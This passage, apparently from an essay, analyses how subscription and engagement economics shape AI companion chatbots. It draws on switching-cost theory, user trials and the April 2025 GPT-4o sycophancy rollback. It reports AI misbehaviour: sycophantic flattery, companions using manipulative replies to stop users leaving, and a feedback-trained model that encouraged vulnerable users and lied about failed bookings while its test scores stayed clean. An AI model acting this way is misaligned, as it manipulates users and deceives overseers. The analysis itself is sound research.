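xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, introduced similar features in a general-purpose chatbot. In July 2025 it added animated companions to Grok for premium users. Euronews (2025) described the first two as Ani, an anime girlfriend who strips to her underwear on command, and Bad Rudy, a red panda who insults people. The companions came with the SuperGrok subscription, and Social Media Today reported that users had to reach a certain relationship level before the sexual mode would go further. Affection levels did therefore unlock features.

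Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), based on tests between November 2025 and January 2026, reports that users rose through the levels by spending time with the companion and doing things it "likes". They could also unlock clothing for it by keeping up a streak. Push notifications invited users to continue earlier scenes, including sexual ones. Free accounts had limited use of Grok, and subscribers got more access to the companions.

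Users paid a subscription for access and gained levels through the time and attention they gave the chatbot. They would have to start again at the lowest level with a rival chatbot, so each new level gives them more to lose by leaving, and the company doesn't have to charge separately for it.

In October 2026 the company, now called SpaceXSI, put the benefits of SuperGrok, a paid plan for the coding tool Cursor and the Premium+ plan of the social network X into one plan at $30 a month, according to its *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026). The three had cost $90 a month in total. The announcement does not mention companions. Someone who pays $30 might want Ani, a coding agent or fewer advertisements, so even exact subscriber numbers wouldn't be enough to work out what the companions earn.

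xAI's companions may not earn much. Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) reported in February that the companions had failed to deliver the engagement the company expected and faced competition from ChatGPT and smaller firms such as Character.AI. This is a single press report, but it qualifies the audit of the five apps because it suggests that a company can copy levels, streaks and flirtation from its competitors and still fail to make people care about the character.

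### Memory, exports and gifts

Companies can charge directly for persona persistence because remembering makes a chatbot a better companion. During the audit, Paradot notified the tester that it was creating memories, but when the tester clicked to see them, the app displayed an offer to upgrade. Users supply the material for these memories by talking, then have to pay to see them, which closely resembles what economists call the hold-up problem.

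*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) examines how users describe such limits, using 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that an automatic classifier judged likely to come from teenagers. It concludes that memory limits, subscriptions, model changes and service interruptions can turn emotional attachment into economic dependence. The search favored posts that mentioned attachment together with distress or disruption, so the results describe how this happens to some users but can't show how many.

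A company can also profit from memory by making it hard to take elsewhere. Klemperer's example is Gillette, which repeatedly redesigned its razors so that other manufacturers couldn't sell blades to fit them. A companion app can get the same result with less effort by not letting users export the character and its history. Users' rights under European data protection law include moving their data to another service, but Rauh and colleagues found that the privacy policies of Linky and Nomi omitted legally required information about users' rights.

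Namvarpour and colleagues recommend that companies let users control a companion's memory and take their data with them. This would make it easier for users attached mainly to a shared history to leave, because a rival company could load the old conversations and continue them. It would do little to weaken a company's hold on users attached to the personality, such as the restaurant owner Cheng Yu, who would not accept a rebuilt companion. An export contains the chat logs and perhaps a description of the character, but not the model that produced its manner.

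Stored memory also makes it easier to win back users who cancel. Farrell and Klemperer distinguish learning costs, which a customer incurs once per seller, from transactional costs, which the customer incurs again on returning. Attachment to a stored character is more like a learning cost. A user who cancels in March can return in June to the same companion with the same history, paying only for the subscription. Cancellation is therefore less final than it is in the formula for lifetime value, and Seewa's "I miss you" emails make sense as an attempt to bring these users back.

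Companies also earn money from the character by selling virtual gifts. All five audited apps have an in-app currency, which obscures how much real money a user is spending and tends to leave a small balance that tempts the user to return. Replika shows the companion in a room the user can decorate, and it sells items for the character. Linky sells random draws of cards of varying rarity, a form of gambling common in mobile games. Outfits and furniture fit Klemperer's definition of an investment specific to one seller, because a user who moved to another app would have to buy them again.

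Gifts are weaker evidence of attachment than they appear, since people also buy outfits for video game characters they have no bond with. Rauh and colleagues disagreed among themselves about how to classify a message in which a character thanked the user for a purchase. Their disagreement is understandable, because users would be disappointed if a character didn't thank them for a gift.

### Access to old versions

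Switching is hardest for users who want one particular model version, because no rival can offer it. In an early case of a company giving access to an old version, Luka let existing Replika users go back to the version with erotic roleplay in March 2023. Limiting the offer to existing users makes sense if the aim was to prevent cancellations, because only they had a relationship with the old version to lose.

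But Luka also had reasons to restore erotic roleplay that didn't depend on attachment. Subscribers had paid for the feature, so restoring it gave them what they had bought. Companies often let existing customers keep what they have even when no one is grieving a loss. In 2026, for example, SpaceXSI let subscribers stay on their old plans with the same price and features. Without figures for cancellations before and after March 2023, the restoration isn't proof that Luka wanted to protect users' attachment.

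Rauh and colleagues take the distress of Replika users as a sign of the leverage such features give companies. Luka's quick reversal suggests that users have leverage too. A company that depends on a devoted group for its income has also made an investment, and the group can threaten to cancel together. Hold-up is worst for the side that can't credibly threaten to leave, and an attached user with nowhere else to go is usually in that position.

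In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, offering users a way to return to the old version of a changed companion made them expect to mourn it less, but the researchers did not ask what users would pay for that option. In 2025, OpenAI put access to GPT-4o behind a paid plan.

In principle, a company could solve the hold-up problem by guaranteeing new subscribers that a version would remain available for two years at a stated price. This would resemble the contracts in Farrell and Klemperer's survey that specify every future price at the start. Users would then know what they were investing in. But if the company later found a fault in the version, such as sycophancy, it would have to break its promise or keep offering the faulty model.

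### Whether the fees only cover costs

Companies have a good reply to the charge of exploitation. They can say that memory and old versions cost money to provide, so charging for a longer memory is no worse than charging for a larger storage locker. To use a long history, the model has to process extra text from it with every reply. An old version needs its own share of the hardware, even when few people are using it. These expenses can surprise even the companies. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk throttled Grok Bot after its usage costs became ‘unsustainably high'*, Musk cut back a popular product because of its usage costs, although Grok Bot is a work tool, not a companion.

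In the two-period model, the later price equals the cost of service plus the switching cost, and only the second part is profit from the customer's difficulty in leaving. A fee for memory that only covers the cost of providing it therefore does not exploit customers. Outsiders can rarely check whether a fee meets this condition, because they see the price of a plan but not the cost of each feature.

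Voice calls and generated images use computing power each time, so they cost more to provide than a relationship status or a virtual jacket, which costs next to nothing once designed. A high markup doesn't prove exploitation, because novels and video games also sell for far more than the cost of one more copy, and the difference pays for the work of making them.

The reply is weakest on timing and honesty. Rauh and colleagues found that all five apps delayed or obscured information about which features cost money, often until the user had begun to use them. Paradot, HiWaifu, Replika and Nomi also misrepresented what users would get after paying. The cost of running a memory explains why companies charge for it, but not why users should learn the price only after creating the memories. Farrell and Klemperer make a similar point about policy, arguing that when early choices commit people for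 a long time, protection against deception matters most at the beginning.

The second premise can hold without exploitation, but it can fail if attached users cost too much to serve. Someone who talks to a companion for four hours a day on a flat-rate plan may cost more than they pay, and the company then loses more the longer they stay. If it loses $3 a month on such a subscriber, their lifetime value is minus $60 at 5% monthly churn and minus $150 at 2%. To profit from their attachment, the company has to limit messages, raise the price or charge for extra use.

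## Whether paying shows that users benefit

Most people who pay for a chatbot they are attached to are adults, and the simplest explanation for their spending is that they get something worth the price. Economists call this reasoning *revealed preference*, which means treating people's choices as evidence of what they want. If a woman pays $20 a month for a companion, she presumably values it at $20 or more, and she knows her own life better than any researcher does. The inference is stronger for a subscription than for most purchases, because a subscriber who renews after a year knows from experience what the product is like.

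There is also evidence that companion chatbots relieve loneliness. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues tested this with short conversations in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), which Knowledge at Wharton describes in *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend*. A chatbot instructed to be useless had no effect on loneliness, and a helpful one without empathy reduced it slightly. A friendly, empathetic and upbeat one reduced it about as much in 15 minutes as talking to another person did. People who talked to the friendly chatbot every day for a week also felt less lonely. Its warmth seems to have made much of the difference, so users who pay for a warm personality may be paying for what helps them.

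Other findings also suggest that chatbots can benefit users. According to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and a wellness-oriented companion improved college students' wellbeing over six weeks. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) mentions a New York pilot program in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and loneliness declined. Some of these people might otherwise have spent the evening alone. Nancy Berlinger, a bioethicist, told Fortune that "it's not nothing", though she doubts that chatbots can replace in-person relationships.

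### Regret and social media

Social media is a useful comparison because many people use it heavily and regret doing so. Most of it is free, but if people's choices always served them, the hours they spend on it should leave them better off. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) cites experiments in which people stopped using social media, including Facebook. They did not appear less happy, and some appeared happier. Similarly, participants in the trial of giving up AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely. Users may still have lost something that questions about happiness don't capture, such as news of old friends.

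*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a field experiment on how much social media use comes from a lack of self-control. The researchers paid some participants to cut down temporarily and let some set limits on their own future screen time. The option to set limits reduced use substantially, and people who are content with how much they use an app have no reason to restrict themselves. Using an economic model of these results, the researchers estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. They also found that people give too little thought to how habits form and are only partly aware of their self-control problems.

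The estimate is evidence against the simplest form of revealed preference, but it doesn't imply that users gain nothing. More than two thirds of the use would remain without self-control problems, and much of that could be what people want. The figure also depends on the economic model, and nobody has produced an equivalent for companion chatbots.

People can also willingly use a product that they wish did not exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, ran experiments with college students whose answers about TikTok and Instagram had financial consequences. By the standard measure, which takes everyone else's use as given, the students benefited from both platforms. When the researchers counted the harm to people who stay off a platform that others use, the overall benefit became negative. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the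 research reports that people without accounts would pay $67 to have others leave TikTok and $39 for Instagram. Many users were trapped because the platform made them worse off, but being the only one to leave would have been even worse.

This result applies less well to chatbots. Users valued TikTok 33% more and Instagram 24% more when their peers were on them, but a companion chatbot's personality is the same whether or not anyone else has one. A similar trap could arise if friends became harder to reach because they were busy with their own companions, but that is speculation.

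### A user with two selves

Kleinberg and colleagues explain how use can rise while users' welfare falls. They compare an online platform to a party host with a bowl of potato chips. A guest eats nearly all of them, so the host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl. But the guest may have been hoping the host would take it away. If the bowl had contained salad, the host would probably have been right to refill it.

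In one mathematical model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The user consumes items one at a time, which could be posts, videos or a chatbot's replies. After each item, there is a probability *p* that the impulsive self wants another, in which case the user continues automatically. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stop. The reflective self gets an average value *v* from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability *q* that it still wants more. For every item consumed, the user also gives up *W*, the value of whatever they would otherwise be doing.

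A session therefore has two phases. The user first consumes 1/(1 − *q*) items on average that the reflective self wants, then another *p*/(1 − *p*) that only the impulsive self wants. The expected length of a session, *T*, and its net benefit to the reflective self, *S*, are:

*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

*S* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and opens it only if it expects *S* to be at least zero. The table gives some results for the invented values *v* = 2 and *W* = 1.

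| Version of the product | *p* | *q* | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Somewhat compulsive | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Very compulsive | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As compulsive as users will tolerate | 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| Better content | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

A company whose average session grew from 5 items to 10 could not tell from session length alone whether it had doubled the benefit to users or eliminated it. If it made the product any more compulsive than in the fourth row, users would expect to be worse off using it and would quit abruptly, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". Until then, every measurement would have looked like evidence that the changes were working.

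The company in this model wants to make users happy, but it can observe only what they do. A feature that appeals to the impulsive self isn't always harmful, since it can please both selves. For example, a chatbot's jokes might make a conversation both harder to leave and more worthwhile. When the researchers model this case, use and benefit rise together up to a point, after which use keeps rising but benefit falls.

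### Advertising and subscriptions

The model has no prices, but if they are added, a company's incentives depend on how it makes money. A company funded by advertising profits from longer sessions, so in the example it would make its product as compulsive as users will tolerate, even though they would no longer benefit from it.

Users renew a flat subscription only if their reflective selves think the whole product is worth the price. If that price is equivalent to 3 units of benefit per session, they would renew only when *p* is about 0.67 or lower. The company also pays for every extra reply, so it would earn most by keeping *p* at zero. By this reasoning, renewals are much better evidence of benefit than time spent, and a subscription company should want its chatbot to be satisfying and brief.

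This is a strong argument for subscriptions, but it assumes that users make an informed decision every month. Many subscriptions renew automatically, so a user who never thinks about the charge keeps paying. Users who don't notice a habit forming, like many in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, will also misjudge what they are paying for.

Attachment causes a further problem because it changes what users lose by leaving. Kleinberg and colleagues leave this out of their model, although they note that formal models of addictive substances include the effect of past consumption on later wellbeing. A woman's companion chatbot might now make her evenings slightly worse than they were before she had it. If canceling would mean weeks of grief, she may be right to renew, even though she would have been better off never starting. Her payment is evidence that staying is better for her than leaving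 now, but the product may still have harmed her.

Dependence can therefore be profitable under a subscription even though heavy use is expensive. Suppose a plan costs $20 a month. A casual subscriber costs $2 a month to serve and has a 10% chance of canceling each month, which gives a lifetime value of $180. A dependent subscriber costs $8 a month to serve but has only a 4% chance of canceling, which gives $300. The casual subscriber would be worth more only if the dependent one cost more than $12.80 a month to serve. At a flat rate, the most profitable subscribers are those who are too attached to cancel but seldom write.

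Subscription businesses become even more like advertising businesses when they sell extras, such as messages or gifts, on top of the monthly fee, because they then profit from additional use. Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* urges lawmakers to warn companies against getting lonely users hooked and then continually raising the cost of keeping the connection.

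### The OpenAI and MIT study

Experiments can test whether chatbots are good for the people who use them. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from OpenAI and MIT asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT with GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

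Participants spent an average of 5.3 minutes a day with the chatbot, barely more than the minimum, though the heaviest user averaged almost 28. People who used the chatbot longer ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with others, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. The link was strongest for emotional dependence.

These links are weak evidence of harm because participants could talk for longer than the minimum time the researchers set, and someone having a bad month may well talk more. Jason Phang, an OpenAI researcher who worked on the study, told Platformer that the findings were preliminary correlations. Average loneliness also fell slightly over the four weeks, but every participant used a chatbot, so the cause could be the season or something else unrelated to ChatGPT. Still, the study gives a company reason to doubt that the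 people who use its chatbot most are the happiest.

### A trial of relationship-seeking models

A more informative experiment, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), varied the chatbot's personality itself. The researchers identified a direction in a language model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. Shifting the model in that direction produced more humor, more claims of emotion and more apparent interest in the person, while shifting it the opposite way made it cold and formal. The researchers created five versions and assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to talk to one of them for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional matters or politics, and let the model draw on earlier conversations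 with only some participants.

The trial was designed to distinguish what psychologists call *liking*, the pleasure an experience gives, from *wanting*, the drive to repeat it. The two normally go together, but in addiction people can want something more and more while enjoying it less. Revealed preference is a reliable guide to whether users benefit only when the two match, because users pay for what they want, whether or not they like it.

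Participants initially found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but the difference fell to 4 points by the twentieth conversation. They never rated the relationship-seeking versions as more helpful. But they were about 6 points sadder at the prospect of the conversations ending, and this sadness grew over the month. Their intention to seek AI companionship in future was also about 6 points higher.

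In this trial, both users' pleasure and their feeling of being understood declined over time, and the feeling of being understood declined faster with the relationship-seeking versions. A fall in pleasure alone would be no cause for concern, because friends also become less exciting as a friendship deepens. After a month, people who had talked to the relationship-seeking versions had no better or worse emotional or social health than people who had talked to the cold ones. People who discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

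The averages combine several kinds of user. The largest group, 45%, came to like and want the chatbot more, as people do with a good product. But 23% wanted it more while liking it less. Some people would have followed this pattern with any version, so the comparison between versions is more useful. Kirk and colleagues estimated that one additional person would follow it for every 23 given a relationship-seeking model instead of a cold one. Among people who also discussed emotional topics, the estimate was one for every 11.

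Users became most attached to moderately relationship-seeking versions, because the most intense one put them off. The median model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the level that produced the most attachment. A company that adjusted its model to increase attachment would therefore choose a level of warmth that was far from exaggerated and that most users would find pleasant.

The trial is a limited test of what subscribers get for their money. Participants reported their sadness and intentions but didn't spend anything, and the trial compared wellbeing only between two kinds of chatbot, so it can't show whether either is better than no chatbot. Still, a comparison between personalities is the relevant one for the argument about revenue. The warmer personality increased demand but had no detectable lasting benefit.

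### Newer trials of flattery and conversation

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of sycophancy. For three weeks, 1,364 people in the US either discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used none. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group felt better after each conversation but ended the study slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with other people as before. The researchers found no improvement in how understood people felt by others.

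In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels and chose one to continue with; 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging one more often said it gave the most objective advice. A company guided by these choices would keep its chatbot sycophantic, although the longer trial suggests that sycophancy does people a little harm.

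Ibrahim and colleagues also help to explain why a subscription doesn't show whether a particular trait is good for users. Subscribers pay for the whole chatbot. A man whose companion helps him through a lonely winter will keep paying for it even if its flattery makes his friends seem tiresome. He benefits overall, but he might benefit more if the company removed the flattery.

The largest trial, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), studied conversation with AI in general. Its sample was 12,365 French adults, according to Osmonbekov. Half were asked to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice, while the others carried on as usual. People in the first group found the conversations pleasant, but they became lonelier and less satisfied with life, reported more depressive feelings and ate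 dinner alone more often. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that a conversation might prolong brooding and leave someone less inclined to call a friend.

This is the opposite of what De Freitas and colleagues found, and the difference in timing may explain it. Their experiments measured loneliness before and after a 15-minute conversation and for up to a week, whereas the French trial measured it after a month. A chatbot could comfort someone at first and later take the place of time with other people. The result may also depend on what the chatbot is compared with. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 new university students, in which a supportive chatbot did no better than a one-sentence daily journal. Only texting another student reduced loneliness. But those students had briefly met their partners in person beforehand,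 as the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* points out, so texting a person had an advantage over the chatbot.

### Whether the trials apply to paying users

People who defend revealed preference can object that these trials gave chatbots to participants who had not asked for them, whereas paying users chose theirs. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked participants whether they would prefer to share an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then assigned the partner at random. Only people who had preferred the AI rated its support as better than a human's. The French trial may therefore understate how much chatbots help people who choose them, since its average includes many people who would never have sought one out.

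But the ratings followed five-minute conversations, and studies of longer use are less encouraging. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained companionship with AI predicted lower wellbeing, and linked this to less interaction with people. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Loneliness seemed to lead people to seek companionship from chatbots, and this use in turn predicted more loneliness. These findings don't establish that chatbot use caused the decline, because something else in people's lives could explain both.

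Using a chatbot also changes what people want. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, talking to an AI made people more willing to choose an AI again, including those who had asked for a human. The researchers also analyzed the 981 participants in the OpenAI and MIT study and found that daily conversations shifted their preferences from people toward AI, but only when the conversations became personal. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that companies' business models amplify this effect.

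A change in preference could be ordinary learning. Someone who expects a chatbot to be useless and finds it kind has a good reason to return. It is more worrying if people return without being better off, as seems to have happened to a minority in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to compare what people would pay with how their wellbeing changes. If the people who would pay the most are those whose wellbeing suffers, a company guided by revenue will serve them badly.

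## How revenue measures can select misaligned traits

The argument about revenue holds only if some traits that attract users are misaligned and companies favor those traits when they choose models by retention and revenue. Companies can do this unintentionally, because measures of use and approval can influence a model's personality at several stages.

### Three routes from a measure to a trait

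Revenue measures can select misaligned traits most directly through a reward signal based on users' approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company uses several reward signals at once. Some reflect whether an answer is correct or safe and others whether users like it, so the model's behavior depends on the weight of each.

Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If the two count equally, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65. The flattering answer wins whenever approval counts for more than a third of the total. Engineers who raise the weight on approval may only intend to give users more say.

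A company can also select for a trait after training, by comparing a handful of finished models in an A/B test and releasing the one with the best results. One such choice may not change the personality much, but repeated choices can add up. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year.

The last route is the system prompt, which needs no new training. A product team can instruct a companion to be affectionate, or to end each reply with a question, and keep whichever wording retains the most users. Because someone has to write the instruction, the resulting trait is hard to call accidental unless it is a side effect, such as flattery from a prompt that asked for warmth.

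### Why an average hides rare harm

Companies usually judge an A/B test by averages, which change little when an update harms only a small minority of users. If an update harms a share *h* of users and changes their return rate by *d*, the average for all users changes by *h* × *d*. A return rate can't change by more than 100 percentage points, so harm to one user in 1,000 changes the average by at most 0.1 percentage points.

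When a company measures the average return rate, a small benefit to most users can easily outweigh the loss of one. Suppose half of all users return each day. An update raises that rate to 50.5% for 999 out of 1,000 users and drives the remaining one away for good. The average rises to about 50.45%, so the update looks like a success.

A small test would also be too noisy to detect the effect. With 10,000 users per version and a return rate near 50%, their return rates would typically differ by about 0.7 percentage points by chance alone. To detect a difference of 0.1 points reliably, a company would need almost four million users per version, and it still wouldn't know why the rate had changed.

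Some users keep using a chatbot that harms them. In the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe people who came back to ChatGPT for many hours every day while it encouraged their delusions. Such users raise average usage. If 999 people send 10 messages a day and one person in crisis sends 500, the average is 10.49, nearly 5% higher than if everyone sent 10.

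ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by late 2025, and OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. This gives an idea of how many vulnerable users an average can conceal. It is not a count of people the chatbot harmed, since many of these users would presumably have been ill without it.

Training on user feedback can also teach a model to treat vulnerable users differently from the majority. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drugs or theft. Most rewarded sensible advice, but 2% rewarded encouragement. The model learned to recognize those users from hints about their character and encourage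 them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were the same as before the training.

The researchers had trouble correcting this. When they mixed in large amounts of safety training, the model's test scores improved but its behavior toward vulnerable users hardly changed. They also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In one setting, the chatbot then stopped lying about failed travel bookings but began to talk users out of booking.

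Williams and colleagues simulated these users and designed their feedback to be exploitable, and they concede that some of it was unrealistic. This matters less than it might seem, because the result requires only a few real users who reward bad advice. The model must also be able to identify those users, and a chatbot that remembers past conversations would have plenty of information for doing so.

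### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

In early 2023, OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tracking was controversial among colleagues, who were used to judging their work by how impressive it was. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. Turley was then overseeing an update to GPT-4o, the default model.

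Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. A version known internally as HH performed best in A/B tests. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

HH also resulted from a change in training. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It had also made changes to improve memory and use fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

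Before a launch, OpenAI staff who know the intended personality well talk to the model in what the company calls a "vibe check". Some of them said HH felt off. OpenAI's account and the newspaper's differ on how clear this warning was. According to OpenAI, the testers were mostly concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI put the favorable user data ahead of the testers' doubts. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

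OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. Users immediately complained about absurd flattery. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot said it had potential. OpenAI also found more serious problems, including replies that fueled anger or urged people to act on impulse. It changed the system prompt late Sunday night to reduce these problems, then began restoring an earlier version of the model on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

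That version, GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. It was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written made the model too sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because GG was better than earlier versions at math, science and coding. GG became the default again for hundreds of millions of people.

The episode is the clearest public example of the mechanism in the fourth premise. Approval influenced the training, return rates counted in favor of HH, and OpenAI released a model with a trait that its own rules discouraged. But neither account reports that anyone calculated what HH would earn. The return rate measures use, and a company could want people to return for reasons other than money. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said people come back when they find ChatGPT useful. Still, the newspaper describes a company under heavy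 pressure to gain users and paying customers, and it is hard to see why the return rate would matter so much without that pressure.

The rollback counts against the last step of the argument, that revenue keeps such traits in place. OpenAI withdrew HH after only a few days, even though it had done well in the tests. But the company noticed the problem largely because the flattery was ridiculous and users said so in public, so a milder version might have stayed in use.

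GG did survive, but reportedly because of its ability in math and coding, so its survival is weaker evidence for the argument than it first appears. A company may keep a model with a fault because the model also has valuable traits. It isn't known whether GG's return rates also counted in its favor.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, which it had not done before, although its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. It also promised to block a launch over a problem with the model's behavior even when A/B tests looked good. If OpenAI keeps to this, the fourth premise applies less to its later models. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, was less validating, but by October the company had set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

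### Chai's training for engagement

Companion companies have been more open about selecting for chatbots that people use more. According to Knox and colleagues, the developers of XiaoIce, a companion with hundreds of millions of users, explicitly optimized it for engagement. In March 2023, Chai Research, which runs the companion app Chai, published its method in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues). The paper describes retention as the measure that companies will often want to optimize.

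Chai's chatbot was a language model trained further on novels, because ordinary conversation data had made its replies bland. The researchers then trained a second, smaller model to predict from a conversation whether a reply would keep the user talking. For every message, the chatbot wrote four replies, and the app sent the one the smaller model scored highest. The method selected among the chatbot's replies without changing the chatbot.

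In one A/B test, the researchers compared three scoring models with no scoring at all over 30 days.

| What the scoring model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10% of users had stayed without scoring, about 13% would have stayed with the best scoring model. In other tests, conversations became up to 70% longer.

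The scoring model that lengthened conversations most was the least effective at improving retention. Retention rose more when the app avoided replies that users would reject, which is a reasonable sign that users were getting what they wanted. This fits the argument that renewals are better evidence of benefit than time spent.

The experiment shows that a company can raise retention by nearly a third through selection alone, without knowing which traits it is selecting. The paper is limited as evidence about misaligned traits because the researchers didn't examine what the winning replies were like. Those replies may have been funnier, more flattering or more sexual. The underlying model was also tiny by current standards.

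### Replies to goodbyes

It is easy to recognize when a companion pleads with a user not to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) looked for this trait in six popular apps. The researchers used GPT-4o to simulate a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each app and sorted them by hand. They judged 59% manipulative in PolyBuzz, 57% in Talkie, 31% in Replika, 26.5% in Character.AI and 13.5% in Chai, an average of 37.4% across these five apps. They found no manipulative replies in the sixth, a wellness app called Flourish.

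Flourish was also the only app that did not sell premium extras at the time. This fits the argument about revenue, but Flourish differs from the others in many ways, including its focus on mental health. The other results don't follow a clear pattern. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertising, but PolyBuzz and Talkie had the highest rates of manipulation and Chai had the lowest of the five. Chai's low rate is surprising given its published method, although the company may have changed it by 2025.

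The team then tested the effects of such replies in two experiments. In one, 1,161 US adults chatted with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones modeled on the apps' replies. They could leave at once or stay for up to 10 more minutes. In the other, 1,137 adults each read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it.

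| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Messages sent after the goodbye | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| A hook ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Physical restraint in role-play | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
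| Neediness ("I exist solely for you") | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The hook worked best, raising the average stay from 16 seconds to 98. People stayed out of curiosity after the hook, and often to answer back in anger after the other replies, not because they were enjoying themselves. In about three quarters of the conversations that continued, the user said again that they were leaving.

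Which of these replies a company kept would depend on what it measured. If it counted only messages or minutes after the goodbye, every manipulative reply would do better than the neutral one. If it counted cancellations, it would probably drop the needy and restraining replies, which annoyed people most. It would keep the hook under either measure, because the hook kept people chatting and made them no more inclined to quit the app afterward. Selecting replies by retention might therefore remove the crudest manipulation and leave the kind that users don't notice.

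The mix of replies in the real apps doesn't look carefully selected, because needy replies were more common than hooks even though they held people for less time and made them much more likely to want to quit. The apps' models may have learned to talk like a clingy lover from fiction and role-play. De Freitas and colleagues leave the cause open and mention training for engagement, developers' instructions and side effects of fine-tuning as possibilities.

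The experiments are also better evidence about engagement than about attachment. Participants had known Jessie for 15 minutes at most, and in a further experiment the hook worked just as well after five minutes as after 15. An attached user may instead find neediness touching. De Freitas predicts in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that such pleas will affect attached users more, because they appeal to the wish to care for someone as well as the wish for comfort, but this has not been tested.

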